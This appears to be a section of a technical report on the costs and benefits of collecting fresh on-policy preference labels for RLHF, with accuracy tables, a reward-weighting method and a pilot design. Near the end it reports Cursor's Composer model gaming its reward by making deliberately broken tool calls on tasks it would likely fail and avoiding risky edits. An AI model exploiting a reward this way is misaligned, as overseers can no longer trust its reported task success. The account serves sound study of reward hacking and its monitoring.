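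*Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the RLHF textbook, describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which a vendor delivers labels weekly for six weeks. Buyers often discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and they hope to see clear improvement by the fourth or fifth week. Since the labels already arrive in six batches, fresh labeling mostly adds the work of updating the model between deliveries. Those updates have to keep to the vendor's schedule. Buyers must book raters for math and coding weeks ahead, and a team that falls behind may end up paying for labels on outputs from a model it no longer trusts.

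Retraining from scratch after every round takes much more compute than a single offline run. Asghari and colleagues call this "computationally onerous" when rounds are frequent, so they make small updates to the existing models instead.

Labels collected for one model can still be useful after that model is replaced. Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's social chatbots, added each new batch of labels to the old ones when they retrained their reward model. The reward model's accuracy on comparisons from September 2024 rose from 72.5% with the labels available then to 74.2% after three more batches. The new labels didn't conflict with the old ones, which the researchers attribute to their nearly constant rating guidelines.

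If the offline policy levels off at a lower quality than the online one, as Shi and colleagues' theory allows, no number of offline labels will be enough to match it. The developer then has to decide whether the better model is worth the full cost of the fresh labels and the rounds needed to collect them.

### Signs that old labels have stopped helping

The most direct check is to collect a few labels on the current policy's responses and see how often the reward model predicts them. The table shows Nie and colleagues' accuracy figures for four versions of their reward model, each trained on all the labels up to a certain date and tested on the choices in the December 2024 batch. In the static format, raters judged the last response in a finished conversation, while in the interactive format they chatted with the model themselves.

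| Latest labels in training | Accuracy on December batch, static | Accuracy on December batch, interactive |
|---|---|---|
| September | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| October | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| November | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% | 66.9% |

Two more batches of older labels raised static accuracy by 4.4 points, and adding December's labels raised it by another 12.3. On interactive chats, the September version was barely better than chance. This decline was as severe as the one in the D2PO experiments, and it happened in a commercial product with human raters. Besides the policy changing between batches, the chatbots gained new features and the prompts came from more recent conversations, so the drop can't be attributed to outdated responses alone.

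This check costs $1,000 for 200 labels at $5 each, and its standard error is about 3.5 points, small enough to tell 73% from 57%. Detecting smaller declines requires cleaner labels. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair and tested reward models before and after training on that data. Measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy stayed at 59.0%, so a developer using single labels would have seen no improvement. On pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

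Another sign is a reward that keeps rising while people's approval doesn't. Nie and colleagues saw this with the twelfth version of their chatbot. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the share of people engaging barely changed. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new version higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. The chatbot had also started using many more emojis.

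The disagreement between the two reward models was visible without a user test. Nie and colleagues now treat it as a warning and try to keep these win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. The limit is based on one failure and a few successes with one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

### When a flat curve is misleading

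Developers may also stop buying labels because adding data no longer improves performance, but it matters which data they added. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a nine-billion-parameter GLM-4 model on more than 200,000 prompts with fixed reward models. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on most reasoning tests, including math and coding, rose quickly at first and then hardly moved.

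The policy's improvement leveled off when Hou and colleagues added training prompts without collecting new preference judgments. In a separate experiment, they gave the reward model more data, using 11,000 math questions with up to 40 solutions each, and it kept getting better at picking the best of several answers. For datasets of equal size, more questions helped more than more solutions per question. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the policy. If so, the plateau is a reason to improve the reward model, possibly with new labels. Because the plateau came from adding prompts, it doesn't support Asghari and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that more preference data brings little improvement.

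*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell noticeably when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper attributes this to a scarcity of good training prompts. The result concerns the prompts used to train the policy, so it doesn't show that more human judgments would have hurt.

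A curve can also look flat because of the scale of its axis. Asghari and colleagues, whose offline policy was still improving at 200,000 labels, recommend a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of the data takes up the same width. Suppose each doubling cuts the gap to a perfect win rate by 7%. A policy with a 65% win rate at 20,000 labels would reach about 67.5% at 40,000 and 69.7% at 80,000. On an ordinary axis, the curve seems to level off, although each doubling still adds more than two points. At $5 a label, however, the first of those doublings costs $100,000 and the second $200,000, so more labels may not be worth the price even if they still improve the policy.

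A developer can check whether more offline labels would still help by retraining the reward model on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones, then testing each version on pairs of old responses and pairs of current ones. If accuracy rises on the old pairs but not on the current ones, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help.

Before paying for fresh labels, developers may benefit from using more computing power to train a larger reward model on the labels they already have. Hou and colleagues replaced a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. With four responses per prompt, the PPO policy's average score over five benchmarks rose from 52.3 to 53.5, compared with 50.7 for the starting model. But the smaller reward model worked better on AlignBench, a test of general preferences, possibly because the larger one had fitted noise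 in people's choices.

### Correcting the reward model without new labels

A developer can also try to get more out of the old labels before buying new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the same labeled pairs but give more weight to those the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is the product of its two responses' importance weights:

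$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The label's own probability cancels out, since people's choice between two texts shouldn't depend on which model wrote them.

A reward model that is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere makes errors that more old labels can't fix. Weighting the preference pairs targets these errors by shifting the model's accuracy toward the responses the policy writes now.

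Ackermann and colleagues train the policy on 100,000 of its own samples, retrain the reward model with the new weights, and repeat. At each stage they reset the KL penalty so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the starting model. They use a large reward model to produce the gold labels and evaluate the results. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset.

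| Policy and task | DPO | Fixed reward model | Corrected reward model, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

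The corrected version did best in every row, with much larger gains on summaries than on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. The method also raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. If a policy makes every token in two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. To avoid such extremes, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001. That turns 17,000 into 1.01, which leaves almost no correction.

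Another experiment points the same way. In a single run on summaries, PPO with a fixed reward model won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Resetting the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4.2 points aren't much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.7 points in the main experiment. A reward model retrained with every weight set to 1 would be a useful comparison. (Simply weakening the KL penalty also helped PPO, but not as much as the full method.)

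A developer risks little by trying Ackermann and colleagues' weighting method, since it needs only computing time and the starting model's probabilities for the labeled responses. Those probabilities may be unavailable for public datasets whose responses came from other companies' models. With very few labels, DPO did better than either version of PPO, and no weighting can help with behavior missing from the old pairs. The researchers compared their method with other ways of using existing labels, not with buying fresh ones, so their results don't show how many labels it would save.

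### A pilot with 4,000 labels

If cheaper remedies don't help enough, a developer can test fresh labels on a small scale. The design below is for a developer who already has some labels and a policy trained on them. The developer collects new labels for both old samples from the starting model and current samples from the trained policy.

1. The starting model answers 2,000 prompts twice each, and the current policy answers 1,000 of the same prompts twice each.
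2. One group of raters judges all 3,000 pairs in mixed order, without knowing which model wrote them.
3. The developer trains three new policies from the same checkpoint with the same number of updates. One uses 1,000 labels on old samples, another uses all 2,000, and the third uses the 1,000 labels on current samples. All three also use the labels the developer already had.
4. A different group of raters compares the third policy with each of the others, on 500 new prompts for each comparison.

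At $5 a label, the pilot costs $20,000 plus computing time. The developer keeps the 3,000 training labels, so only the final comparisons, which cost $5,000, have no further use.

Training another policy on twice as many old samples lets developers connect the result to the break-even rule. If the policy trained on current samples beats the one trained on an equal number of old samples and ties with the one trained on twice as many, the gain from the newly purchased labels is about 2. If it beats both, the gain is above 2. If it loses to the policy trained on an equal number of old samples, that would suggest fresh samples aren't worth buying yet. With 500 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a 52% win rate would be too close to 50% to show which policy is better. Repeating the training with another random seed would show how much of the difference is due to chance in training.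 This needs no new training labels, but raters would have to judge the additional policies.

The final raters should not have labeled any of the training data. Otherwise the policy trained on current samples might win by appealing to that group's habits, as may have happened with copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. AI judges are cheaper but can exaggerate how noticeable an improvement is. In a small blinded test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%. A majority of human raters preferred the trained model on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%. Both groups favored the trained model about five to one when ties are left out, but people saw no difference far more often.

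If a chat always continues from the response the rater prefers, the history gradually comes to suit one model, so Nie and colleagues choose at random which response continues the conversation. They also keep evaluation prompts separate from training prompts. Once a product has enough users, they test new models on real traffic, typically sending 10% of it to each version for a week.

A win rate alone can miss side effects. When Pan and colleagues added 10% on-policy data to good existing data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. The pilot should therefore include the other tests the developer would run before a release.

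A pilot can also be too small to show the benefit of fresh labels. In the protein experiment, fresh collection brought no advantage with 100 labels but a large one with 1,000. The pilot tests only one refresh, so it doesn't measure how much a third or fourth round would add. A clear win justifies buying the next round, after which the developer can check again.

### What developers disclose about their choices

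Public accounts more often give companies' reasons for refreshing their data than evidence that refreshing saves labels. Meta collected human judgments weekly for *Llama 2* because the model's responses kept changing and the reward model had to stay accurate on the latest version. About once a week, Anthropic replaced the policies its crowdworkers were judging. Lambert cites early reports like these in support of on-policy data but writes that the need for it "is not well documented". Weekly rounds could also partly reflect how vendors deliver labels, so the schedule alone doesn't show that either company had measured a benefit.

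Nie and colleagues compared training the same model on prompts from its latest conversations with training it on prompts from older versions' conversations. In a user test, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth. This supports using recent prompts, but it doesn't show that labels on recent responses are worth buying. They do most of their improvement work with online reinforcement learning, but use offline DPO on a small dataset for urgent safety and style fixes because it is simple and works well enough.

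Other companies also still use offline human data in training. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, describes offline preference tuning for multilingual skills on a mix of human-labeled and synthetic data. Cohere may have done this because skilled raters are hard to schedule in many languages, which would make each extra round of labeling expensive, but this is an inference.

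Products that learn from their users have very different costs. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion rather than comparing two. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. It then does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

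Labels like these cost Cursor almost nothing, so the break-even rule would give it no reason to refresh its data. Cursor says it does so because its training method needs samples from the current policy. After each update, it releases the new version and collects data from it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the reduction came from suggestions people didn't want. That is a real improvement for users, but the comparison is with the previous model, so it doesn't show how well the same amount of older data would have worked.

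Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. It argues that user feedback is already noisy, and that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of optimizing a behavior past the point where it helps. In user tests, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

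Frequent updates didn't prevent Cursor's Composer model from exploiting its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Engineers fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures, and caught the second because they were monitoring how often the model edited code. Developers should include this kind of monitoring in the cost of a round, even when the labels are free.

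Free feedback doesn't always replace paid labels. Nie and colleagues tried five signals from their chatbot's users, including emoji reactions and written feedback, and found them noisy even after heavy filtering. They used two to help select training examples: whether a user continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up. Judgments from trained annotators remained the main source of reward. Accepting a code edit is fairly direct evidence that it was useful, whereas people may continue a conversation for many reasons, including to complain about the last answer.
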